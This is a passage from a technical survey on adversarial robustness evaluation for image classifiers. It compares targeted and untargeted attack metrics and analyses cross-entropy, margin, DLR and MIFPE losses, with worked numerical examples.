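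When attacks succeed less often, the measures can diverge. Imagine an attack that hits its target on 5% of the pictures and pushes another 35% into some third class. The evaluator could report that the model resisted the targeted goal 95% of the time, or that its accuracy under attack was 60%. Both statements are true. For the untargeted goal, though, the 35% are also successful attacks, so true robust accuracy is at most 60%:

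true untargeted robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the targeted attack ≤ 100% − target hits

A targeted attack aims for one class and does not deliberately search for the others. The accuracy that remains after an untargeted attack is therefore more useful for judging a defence, although it can still greatly overestimate robustness.

Evaluations differ in how they measure targeted attacks. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used random targets but reported accuracy, regardless of whether the attack hit its target. Qin and colleagues reported the rate of target hits for random-target attacks and accuracy for untargeted ones. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* also measures targeted attacks by target hits and untargeted ones by accuracy. A reader who sees only that a test was "targeted" can't tell whether the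 number is accuracy or the rate of target hits.

Comparing targeted and untargeted success rates can also mislead when their denominators differ. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes the success rate of an untargeted attack over the pictures that the model originally classified correctly, but that of a targeted attack over all the pictures. Suppose that a model classifies 50 of 100 pictures correctly and an untargeted attack breaks 25 of them, for a success rate of 50%. A targeted attack might hit its targets on those same 25 pictures and on all 50 that were already wrong, for a success rate of 75%. The different denominators make the targeted goal look easier than the untargeted one, although it cannot be easier for attacks at full strength on the same pictures.

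### Do all errors matter?

The main argument for targeted tests is that some errors are trivial. Kurakin and colleagues consider untargeted attacks adequate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes that are easy to tell apart. They warn that on ImageNet such attacks may produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a model labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman, and regard targeted success as the more meaningful measure of an attack on ImageNet.

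There is good evidence that many untargeted errors are of this kind. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 pictures that seven networks all classified correctly. They generated adversarial examples on one network and recorded the wrong labels that other networks gave them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the top five classes for the original picture. Errors spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes would have landed in the top five only about 0.4% of the time, since one of those five was the true class.

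Of the adversarial examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were misclassified as another canine. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so the figure would have been about 13% if the errors had been spread evenly across all classes. For cats and their relatives, which have 13 classes, 51.3% of the errors stayed within the group, compared with about 1% under an even spread.

These were transfer attacks with a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the usual budget for ImageNet, so the exact percentages may not hold for white-box tests. However, *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports a similar tendency for white-box attacks. The classes that a network ranked highest after an attack were generally similar to the original class in both appearance and meaning. In a few cases, the attack led to a class with similar visual patterns but a very different meaning.

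*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) used the dog-breed argument to justify training and testing an ImageNet defence with targeted attacks only. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the advice to use targets applied to evaluating attacks, not to showing that a defence is secure.

I think the reply is right, because a random target is a poor way to separate serious errors from trivial ones.

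For a picture of a dog, about 13% of random targets are also canines. More importantly, the test misses every serious error except the one it happens to draw as its target. Suppose an attack can change the label of each dog picture only to one of two other breeds or to airplane. The attacker can cause a serious error on every picture, but the random target is the airplane class only once in 999 draws on average.

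A better response is to define which errors are serious and count all of those. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) does this with a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of each confusion between a true class and a wrong one. If S is the set of wrong classes with a cost above zero, the attacker succeeds with any perturbation in

the union of T(k) over all classes k in S

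The goal is untargeted if S contains every wrong class and targeted if it contains only one. Robustness for a set implies robustness for any subset of it. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) certifies robustness of this kind and assigns zero cost to confusions that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) takes a simpler approach, sorting ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups and directing its attack at labels outside the true group. Under such a grouping, robust accuracy in the airplane example would still be zero, but it would be 100% if all three reachable classes were dog breeds.

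*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) notes that the costs of errors may be hard to quantify, and that the threat model must also state whether the attacker knows them. Costs also depend on the use. Confusing two breeds is harmless in a photo album but could matter to a vet. A claim of general robustness doesn't specify a use, so counting every error is the natural default. A developer who wants to exclude some errors should list them before the test, because otherwise they could declare any failure trivial afterwards.

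Some attackers need a particular error. A clear case is face recognition, where an intruder may need to pass as one particular employee. But the attacker chooses the employee, so a defender who doesn't know the choice in advance has to guard against impersonation of any employee. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. This restricts which inputs the attacker starts from, but a detector with two labels has only one wrong label for a malicious program, so the targeted and untargeted goals are the same.

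This suggests testing the target that is easiest to reach, which is the worst case for the defender. In one of their ways of choosing a target, Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong class and report the easiest. If the search is perfect, the result is the same as for the untargeted goal, by the union above. Attacking all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so they sampled 100. In the 3-in-999 example, such a sample would miss all three reachable classes for about 73% of the pictures.

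Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating explicitly which is which. They list this among checks that apply to a smaller share of evaluations, not among their central requirements. An untargeted attack should be easier in theory, but targeted attacks sometimes work better in practice, because lowering the model's confidence in the true class is not the exact inverse of raising its confidence in another. If a targeted attack leaves the model with lower accuracy than an untargeted one on the same images, the untargeted search was too weak.

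### Tasks without a single true label

This argument assumes that each input has one true label, so that "any error" has an obvious meaning. In segmentation, a model labels every pixel, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count one wrong pixel as a failure or report the share of wrong pixels. Image denoising has no classes. *CosPGD* (2023) runs what it calls non-targeted attacks on denoising models and measures the damage with two scores for how closely the output matches a clean reference picture. To turn such a score into a success rate, the evaluator would need to choose a threshold, and the rate would depend on that choice. Text generation is harder still, because many answers to the same question can be acceptable. An evaluator of a language model might count any factually wrong answer as a failure, or any answer that breaks a stated safety rule, and also needs a reliable way to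 judge each answer. Once the evaluator has defined the set of failures, the same ordering applies, because a model that resists every failure in the set also resists any particular one.

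## What does cross-entropy make an attack do?

An attacker with an untargeted goal can either raise the cross-entropy of the true class (an untargeted loss) or lower that of one chosen wrong class (a targeted loss). The two losses push the logits in different directions.

### The push on the logits

With softmax written out, the cross-entropy of the true class y is

CE(z, y) = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

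The first term depends only on the true class's own logit and falls by 1 for each point that this logit rises. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z(k) is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just p(k). Adding the two gives

∂CE/∂z(k) = p(k) for a wrong class k, and p(y) − 1 for the true class

As a vector, this is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The untargeted attack increases this loss, so it follows p − e_y. The targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of its target t, so it follows −(p − e_t) = e_t − p. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of losses.

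Take a network with three classes that gives a picture the logits (4, 2, 1), where class 1 is the true one. The probabilities are about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), and the possible directions are:

| What the attack does | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy of class 1 | −0.156 | +0.114 | +0.042 |
| Lowers the cross-entropy of class 2 | −0.844 | +0.886 | −0.042 |
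| Lowers the cross-entropy of class 3 | −0.844 | −0.114 | +0.958 |

Every row adds up to zero, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The untargeted attack pushes both wrong classes up. Class 2, the closest to class 1, gets 0.114 of the 0.156, or 73% of the upward push. The attack aimed at class 3 pushes class 2 down. This helps an attacker who needs class 3, since class 3 has to overtake class 2 as well as class 1. But it hinders an attacker who would accept any error, because class 2 has the smallest gap to close.

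A wrong class's share of the untargeted push is p(i)/(1 − p(y)), which depends only on how the wrong classes' logits compare with each other. With two wrong classes, the one with the higher logit gets 73% of the push if it leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. With many classes, the push can spread very thinly. If the top wrong class on ImageNet led the other 998 wrong classes by 2, and those were all tied, it would get only 0.7%.

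### From the logits to the picture

The attacker can't set the logits directly, and a change to one colour value usually moves all of them at once. The chain rule combines these effects: multiply the gradient of each logit with respect to the picture by the push on that logit, and add up the results. Croce and Hein write the untargeted gradient in this form:

∇ₓCE(x, y) = (p(y) − 1) ∇ₓz(y) + the sum over wrong classes i of p(i) ∇ₓz(i)

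Since the wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p(y), each of them can take its own share of the true-class term. The two attacks then follow

untargeted: the sum over all i ≠ y of p(i) ∇ₓ[z(i) − z(y)]

targeted: the sum over all i ≠ t of p(i) ∇ₓ[z(t) − z(i)]

In the example, the untargeted direction is 0.114 times the gradient of class 2's gap to class 1, plus 0.042 times the gradient of class 3's gap to class 1. The direction towards class 3 is 0.844 times the gradient of class 3's gap to class 1, plus 0.114 times the gradient of class 3's gap to class 2.

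Yu and colleagues regroup the untargeted gradient by rank. For the example, their version is

0.156 ∇ₓ[z(2) − z(1)] + 0.042 ∇ₓ[z(3) − z(2)]

The first term helps close the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. The second helps close the gap between the second- and third-highest scores, which doesn't cause an error by itself.

PGD under the maximum norm keeps only the sign of this gradient for each colour value, so the overall size of the weights makes no difference unless they all round to zero, which can happen when the model is extremely confident. The ratio of the weights matters whenever changing a colour value helps one rival and hurts another.

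### Settling on an unreachable rival

Suppose that the attacker can alter the picture only through a single number u, which is 0 for the original and may go from −1 to 1. The true class's logit stays at 4, and the other two are

z(2) = 2 + 1.5u and z(3) = 1 − 3.5u

The attack cannot make the model predict class 2, because that class's logit never gets above 3.5. At u = −1, the logit for class 3 is 4.5, and the model wrongly predicts class 3.

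At u = 0, class 2 contributes 0.114 × 1.5 = 0.171 to the slope of the cross-entropy, and class 3 contributes 0.042 × (−3.5) = −0.147. The total is slightly positive, so the attack increases u. This raises the probability of class 2 and lowers that of class 3, which makes the next slope more positive. The attack ends at u = 1 with logits (4, 3.5, −2.5), and the predicted label is still correct. For the attack aimed at class 3, the slope at the same starting point is −3.52, so that attack decreases u and finds the error.

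More steps would not help the untargeted attack, but a different starting point might. The slope changes sign at about u = −0.03, so a random start leads to the error a little less than half the time. With two random starts, at least one leads to it about 73% of the time.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe this failure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their one-number example uses the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit), and the attack succeeds 75% of the time with two random starts. They point out that for a linear classifier, both the margin loss and cross-entropy are convex functions of the input, so they curve upwards like a bowl. An attack that increases such a loss ends up on whichever side of the minimum it started.

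They also drew a million random three-class linear classifiers and ran ordinary PGD on each from two random starts. PGD always found an error when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. These are tiny artificial models, so we can't infer much about real networks from the percentage itself. The direction of the effect is more worrying, because a good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable, and so an untargeted attack may more often climb towards a class it can't reach as defences improve.

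### A higher loss can be further from an error

In the example with u, cross-entropy at least ranks the two ends correctly. It is 0.48 at u = 1 and 0.99 at u = −1, so a perfect search for the highest loss would have found the error. This isn't always true, as the altered panda pictures in the first section showed. For a clearer case, compare two possible outputs of a model with four classes, where the first class is the true one:

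- Probabilities of (0.30, 0.24, 0.23, 0.23) give the correct label, with a cross-entropy of 1.20.
- Probabilities of (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0) give a wrong label, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. (Softmax never reaches exactly 0, but it can come as close as needed.)

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but the model errs when any other class has a higher probability.

The range in which the loss leaves the label undecided is easy to work out. If the model errs, some wrong class has at least the probability of the true class. The two can't add up to more than 1, so the true class has at most 1/2, and the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. If the model is right, the true class has the highest probability of all K classes. The highest is never below the average, 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. Hence

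loss below log 2: certainly correct

loss above log K: certainly an error

loss in between: could be either

| Number of classes | True-class probability that settles nothing | Loss that settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | exactly 50% | exactly 0.69 |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 10% to 50% | 0.69 to 2.30 |
| 100 | 1% to 50% | 0.69 to 4.61 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 0.1% to 50% | 0.69 to 6.91 |

With two classes, every error has a higher cross-entropy loss than every correct output. With three or more, a correct output can have a higher loss than an error, and the range of losses where this can happen widens with each added class. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses the two ends of this range as its example. With K classes, a correct output that gives every class nearly equal probability has a loss close to log K, while an error that splits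 the probability almost evenly between two classes has a loss close to log 2.

The evaluator can avoid part of this problem by checking the label after every step instead of only at the end, so that an attack still counts as a success if it passes through an adversarial example on its way to a higher loss. Gowal and colleagues write PGD this way, and their version can stop at the first error. But the loss also determines where the search goes. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, returns to the point with the highest loss so far whenever it shortens its steps, so a misleading loss also affects where the search resumes.

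### Consistency

Tramèr and colleagues ask that an attack loss be *consistent*, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. Several of the evaluations they re-examined used an inconsistent loss. Better optimisation can't fix an inconsistent loss, though it might help with one that is only hard to maximise.

Cross-entropy is inconsistent in this sense when there are three or more classes. Robey and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that takes two numbers as input. The original input has scores (1, 0, 0), and the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of at most 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at a point with scores (0.2, 0, 0), which the classifier still labels correctly. Another permitted point, with scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.92.

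That particular case depends on how the budget measures distance. If each number could move by 0.8 separately, as in the maximum norm, the attacker could make both changes in full and cross-entropy would lead to an error. Other cases fail under the maximum norm too. Return to the picture with logits (4, 2, 1), and let the attacker change two numbers, u and v, each between −1 and 1, with

z(2) = 2 + 2u − 0.1v and z(3) = 1 + 0.45u + 2.45v

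| u, v | Logits | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.17 | class 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4, 3.9, 3.9 | 1.03 | class 1 |
| 1, −1 | 4, 4.1, −1 | 0.75 | class 2 |

Cross-entropy is highest in the permitted region at u = v = 1, where two other classes score almost as high as the correct one but neither exceeds it. PGD from the original picture reaches this point without passing through an error, so checking the label at every step wouldn't help. An attacker who gave up on class 3 and lowered v would have caused a misclassification as class 2. The loss has a lower peak at that error, and a few random starts would end there. An imperfect optimiser might therefore find an error that a perfect one would miss.

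Cross-entropy works well in training because, when divided by log 2, it is an upper bound on the error (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). It is at least 1 whenever the model errs and never negative. Training lowers this bound, which forces the error down too, but an attacker who raises the bound need not raise the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes, before any experiment, that this weakness follows from the formulation itself. Robey and colleagues therefore want the attacker to maximise a different function from the one the defender minimises. The margin loss would qualify, since it is positive exactly when the model errs.

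An attack can succeed without a consistent loss, though consistency is a sensible demand. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly broke their own rule when they attacked EMPIR, a defence in which three networks of different numerical precision vote on the label. They averaged the networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. This loss doesn't match a majority vote. If two networks give the true class 49% and a single wrong class 51%, while the third gives the true class 100%, the true class averages 66%, but the majority vote picks the wrong class. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget more than three times as large.

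### Why cross-entropy is the default all the same

Attacks use cross-entropy partly because it is convenient. Most classifiers are trained by minimising it, so the code to compute it and its gradient already exists, and the attacker only has to extend the gradient computation back to the input image. Attack software then reinforced the habit. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, report that CleverHans, a widely used attack library, had cross-entropy built into some of its attacks. When they trained networks on squared error instead, they had to modify the library's attacks to match.

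There is also a theoretical reason. Mądry and colleagues describe robust training as a single problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is training. Both use the same loss L, for example cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy for both helps the defender, because if the true inner maximum for a picture is below log 2, no permitted change can cause an error. However, PGD can't establish that the maximum is below log 2, because it may miss the true maximum.

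Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reliably increases cross-entropy. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For several images, they repeated the attack from 100,000 random starts each, and the final losses clustered tightly even though the points lay far apart. This is good evidence that PGD increases the loss effectively, but the loss alone does not always determine the label the model predicts. With ten classes, the model can predict different labels for two points that both have a loss of 1.5.

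In training, the mismatch may do little harm. Robey and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against ordinary 10-step PGD and another against a 10-step attack on the margins. Peak robustness was almost the same, with the best versions from the two runs at 44.36% and 44.32% accuracy under Auto-PGD at 8/255. Robustness lasted better in the second network, which was still at 44.12% at the end of training, while the first had fallen to 42.62%.

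Cross-entropy also works well in the early steps of an attack, provided the model isn't too confident. Every wrong class contributes to the gradient according to its probability, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one to target at the start. As one wrong class becomes more probable than the others, its share of the gradient grows smoothly. The gradient of the margin loss, however, comes only from the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so it can jump when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring.

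This breadth sometimes gives better results. Croce and Hein kept untargeted cross-entropy in AutoAttack partly because it did best against randomised defences. In their nine tests of such defences, it left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than their own alternative loss did. Yu and colleagues compared losses under 100 steps of PGD. Cross-entropy left slightly lower accuracy than the margin loss on all five of their MNIST networks, by at most 0.24 points, but the margin loss did better on most of their CIFAR-10 networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found the margin loss more reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy on some models, and concluded that no single loss is reliable enough.

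## When does cross-entropy miss adversarial examples, and what replaces it?

Cross-entropy can lead an attack to the wrong place even when the computer calculates every gradient exactly. In practice, the gradient can also become too small for the computer to store, and then the attack stops moving.

### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the network's predictions and its true robust accuracy stay the same. Cross-entropy does change, because softmax depends on the differences between logits, which are now 100 times larger.

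In the earlier example, where class 1 is the true class, the picture's logits change from (4, 2, 1) to (400, 200, 100), and the probability of class 2 falls to about e^−200, or 10^−87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, is about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero, which is called *underflow*. The stored probabilities are (1, 0, 0), so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to every logit is zero. PGD then never leaves its random starting point, and the evaluator measures little more than accuracy under random noise.

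| Multiplier | Probability of class 2 | Class 2's share of the upward push | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 50% | usable |
| 1 | 11% | 73% | usable |
| 10 | 2 × 10^−9 | over 99.99% | partly lost |
| 100 | 10^−87 | almost 100% | zero |

This happened with Neural Level Sets, a published CIFAR-10 defence. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) reports gaps of up to about 25,000 between this network's two highest logits. In that paper's attack, the network kept 79.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss.

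A white-box attacker can divide the logits but has to choose the divisor. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied one network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the accuracy under PGD changed markedly. Underflow accounts for the failures at large factors. Small factors also matter, and the third column of the table suggests this is because they divide the push almost evenly among the wrong classes, even those far behind.

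### Underflow and rounding

The cross-entropy gradient underflows to zero when the gap between the two highest logits passes a threshold. Yu and Xu give this threshold as about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. An example with a gap of 200 therefore has no gradient in 32-bit arithmetic but still has one in 64-bit.

Rounding causes a smaller error that starts earlier. With a multiplier of 10, the true class, class 1, has a probability of about 0.999999998. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1. The push on class 1 should be −2 × 10^−9, but a direct calculation gives 0. The push on class 2 is not rounded to 0, because floating-point formats store small and large numbers with about the same relative precision until the small ones underflow. The attack therefore still raises class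 2 but no longer lowers class 1.

Yu and Xu argue that rounding error explains many failures on networks where the gap between the top two logits is too small to cause underflow. Of the three defences they examined, one had gaps below 1 and another had gaps below 10. They rescaled the logits at every step to hold the gap at a chosen value T, and PGD worked best with T near 1. In a separate two-class calculation, the relative rounding error was also smallest near T = 1.

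The match is suggestive, but even with perfect arithmetic, changing T also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. Yu and Xu's own check is evidence against rounding as the main cause. In 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit, the attack's results followed a similar pattern and accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. The evidence for underflow is much stronger.

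### The margin loss

The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner avoids softmax altogether:

margin = (highest wrong-class logit) − z(y)

For the logits (4, 2, 1), the margin loss is 2 − 4 = −2. The attack raises the logit of class 2 and lowers that of class 1 with equal weight, and gives class 3 no weight. If the logits are 100 times larger, the loss is −200 and its gradient is 100 times larger, which does not change a signed step. Croce and Hein point out that the loss still depends on scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. For instance, a developer could make the logits so small that their gradients underflow.

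The margin loss also repairs the inconsistency of cross-entropy. In exchange, the attacker loses the information in the other logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, observe that the margin loss is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one that lowers the true class and one that raises the top rival m:

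−log p(y) + log p(m) = z(m) − z(y)

In the example, the sum is 0.17 − 2.17 = −2. The untargeted objective pushes class 3 up by 0.042 and the targeted objective for class 2 pushes class 3 down by 0.042, so the two cancel.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein's *difference-of-logits ratio* (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between logits. Sort the logits from highest to lowest and call them s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on. Then

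DLR = (highest wrong-class logit − z(y)) / (s(1) − s(3))

The example gives (2 − 4)/(4 − 1) = −0.67. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both differences by that constant, so the logits (400, 200, 100) also give −0.67. The value lies between −1 and 0 while the model is correct and becomes positive when it errs. The formula needs at least three classes.

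Because of its denominator, the DLR also rises when the third-largest logit falls. At logits (4, 2, 1), with class 1 the true class, the gradient of the DLR is (−0.11, +0.33, −0.22), so the attack pushes class 3's logit down twice as hard as the true class's. Changing the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the DLR from −0.67 to −0.50, although class 2 is no closer to overtaking class 1.

To aim at a chosen class t, Croce and Hein use

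targeted DLR = (z(t) − z(y)) / (s(1) − [s(3) + s(4)]/2)

With the old denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the model was correct and t had the third-highest logit, so the attack would have no gradient. Averaging the third and fourth logits, which requires at least four classes, prevents this. If the example had a fourth class with a logit of 0, the loss would be −2/3.5, or −0.57, when aiming at class 2 and −0.86 when aiming at class 3. A positive loss means that t has a higher logit than the true class, so the model has made an error even if another class has the highest logit.

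Croce and Hein compared the margin loss with DLR on 43 deterministic models, taking the best result from several versions of PGD for each loss. Accuracy under the margin-loss attacks was up to 21 points higher than under the DLR attacks, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR therefore looks like the safer choice, although it doesn't always produce the stronger attack.

Xu and colleagues remove the scale in another way. Apart from a constant, each class's logit is the length of the network's final feature vector, times the length of that class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. They apply cross-entropy to the cosines alone, which rescaling can't change. But the network's decision also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors. If two classes have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 and weight vectors of length 1 and 2, the second class has the higher logit despite its lower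 cosine.

### MIFPE

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed what goes into it. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

MIFPE = CE(T × z/Δ, y), with Δ = s(1) − s(2) and T = 1

In the example, Δ is 2, so the attack uses the logits (2, 1, 0.5) and gets a loss of 0.46. The logits (400, 200, 100) give the same numbers. Every class keeps some influence, and the gap between the top two logits is always 1, far below any underflow threshold.

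The attacker has to treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the scaled gap would always be 1, and no change to the image could reduce it. The attack could then raise the loss only by bringing the lower-ranked classes relatively closer, for example by pushing the top rival down.

Treating Δ as fixed solves this within a single step, but makes the values from different steps hard to compare. Suppose an attack has moved the logits from (4, 2, 1) to (4, 3.9, 3.4). Class 2 is now very close to overtaking class 1, yet MIFPE has fallen from 0.46 to 0.32, because class 3 is now far behind relative to the tiny gap between classes 1 and 2. An attack that returns to its highest-loss point could therefore go back to a worse one. This may explain why, on all ten of Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, MIFPE left 0.05 to 1.47 points more accuracy with Auto-PGD, which makes such returns,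 than with ordinary PGD. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did at least as well as PGD on all ten.

Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced T = 1 with a factor t*, which the attacker recalculates before every step. They choose the scale at which rounding least affects the part of the gradient that matters. They consider untargeted and targeted attacks, each before and after success, and these four cases reduce to two rules, depending on whether the class named in the loss has the highest logit.

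**The named class is highest.** This is true of an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, and of a targeted attack that has. The weight on the top-two gap is

(t/Δ) × (1 − p(top))

where p(top) is the top class's probability after rescaling. A larger t raises the first factor but lowers the second, so there is a best value in between. The equation for it has t on both sides, so the attacker has to solve it numerically. For (4, 2, 1), t* is about 1.23, and the loss is 0.37.

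**Another class is highest.** This is true of an untargeted attack after success and a targeted attack before it. Here the useful weights keep growing with t until something underflows, so Yu and colleagues go up to that limit:

t* = max{1, λ × (s(1) − s(2)) / (s(1) − logit of the named class)}

λ is the underflow threshold. For an attack aimed at class 3 in the example, t* is 103.3 × 2/3, or about 69. The rescaled logits are roughly (138, 69, 34), and the push is almost exactly −1 on class 1, 0 on class 2 and +1 on class 3. At this scale, targeted cross-entropy has in effect become a margin between the target and the top class.

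The derivation assumes the same maximum rounding error however small the weight is. That is reasonable for the true class's weight, which is computed by subtracting a probability from 1, but it overstates the error for the wrong classes' weights. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. The gain over T = 1 was at most 0.19 points on their CIFAR-10 models under the maximum norm, and results were slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

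The table compares the losses on the example. The pushes are the rates at which each loss changes with the original logits.

| Loss | Value at (4, 2, 1) | Value at (400, 200, 100), 32-bit | Push on classes 1, 2 and 3 at (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0, no gradient | −0.16, +0.11, +0.04 |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | −1, +1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.11, +0.33, −0.22 |
| MIFPE, T = 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.19, +0.12, +0.07 |
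| MIFPE, T = t* | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.19, +0.12, +0.07 |

### Following one rival

Because the margin loss follows only the top rival, it can lead an attack towards a class that the attack can't reach. Take the two examples from the previous section, first the one where the attacker controls a single number, u, and then the one with two numbers. Starting from the unaltered picture and taking small steps, PGD does the following:

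| Loss | Only class 3 is reachable | Reaching class 2 means giving up class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | misses the error | misses the error |
| Margin | misses the error | finds the error |
| DLR | misses the error | finds the error |
| MIFPE, T = 1 | finds the error | misses the error |

In the first example, the margin loss is even worse than cross-entropy from random starts. It leads to the error only if the attack starts where class 3 already outscores class 2, which is 40% of the range. Cross-entropy succeeds from about 48% of the range and MIFPE from 56%.

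Yu and Xu also tested whether leaving out logits weakens an attack. They deliberately caused underflow by rescaling the logits so that only the highest few affected the gradient. The attack grew stronger as they included more logits, which supports using all of them. However, including more logits required a smaller scale, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of logits from that of the scale.

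### Imbalanced gradients

Even with only two classes, the gradients of the margin loss's two terms can point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a one-dimensional input that starts at 0 and that the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and 2. Suppose that, near the start, moving right lowers the true class's logit by 3 points per unit and moving left raises the rival's by 1. Moving right then raises the margin by 3 − 1 = 2 points per unit, so PGD moves right. But the slopes change farther from the start, and the only error is on the left, where an attack that followed the rival's logit alone would find it.

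For real networks, Ma and colleagues compute a ratio from the colour values on which the two halves of the margin disagree. They sum the size of the margin's gradient over the values where the rival's half is stronger, do the same where the true class's half is stronger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Several defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary adversarially trained network. On four of these defences, 20 steps of PGD on the rival's logit alone succeeded more often than PGD on the full margin. On the ordinary adversarially trained network, using only half of the margin weakened the attack, as expected. In one case, the attack could succeed by moving in a direction that raised the true class's logit.

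Their remedy, *margin decomposition*, spends the first steps on one half of the margin and then switches to the full margin, alternating the starting half between restarts. It lowered the measured robustness of 6 of 17 defences by more than 2 points compared with the best single attack among their baselines. They name label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes a little probability, as a major cause. The usual checks for gradient masking do not detect the problem. The ratio can reveal an imbalance but doesn't predict how far an evaluation has overstated robustness.

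An attack can also compute its loss from a network's intermediate layers instead of its final logits. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained extra classifiers on these layers in several defended networks and ran PGD on the classifiers' losses. The resulting images often fooled the full networks too, including ones that had resisted PGD on the final output.

### Recent losses

Work since 2024 has mostly tried to combine the breadth of cross-entropy with the margin's focus on the top rival. Xie and colleagues use the *probability margin*, the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. In the example it is 0.114 − 0.844 = −0.73, and the pushes are −0.23, +0.20 and +0.03. The small push on class 3 shrinks to zero as the top rival's probability approaches the true class's. Because the loss uses softmax, multiplying the logits by 100 erases its gradient too.

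On 29 models from RobustBench, attacks using the probability margin lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin. That comparison did not include MIFPE. In other results from the same paper, MIFPE under ordinary PGD did better than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models and 3.3 points worse on the remaining one, an ImageNet model.

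*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the inconsistency of cross-entropy and gives a real example, using two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 picture, both within 8/255 of the original. The first had a cross-entropy of 1.196 but was still classified correctly, with a probability of 30% for the true class and 20% for the nearest rival. The second had a lower cross-entropy, 1.057, but was misclassified, with 35% for the true class and 57% for a wrong one. Numerical error did not cause this inconsistency.

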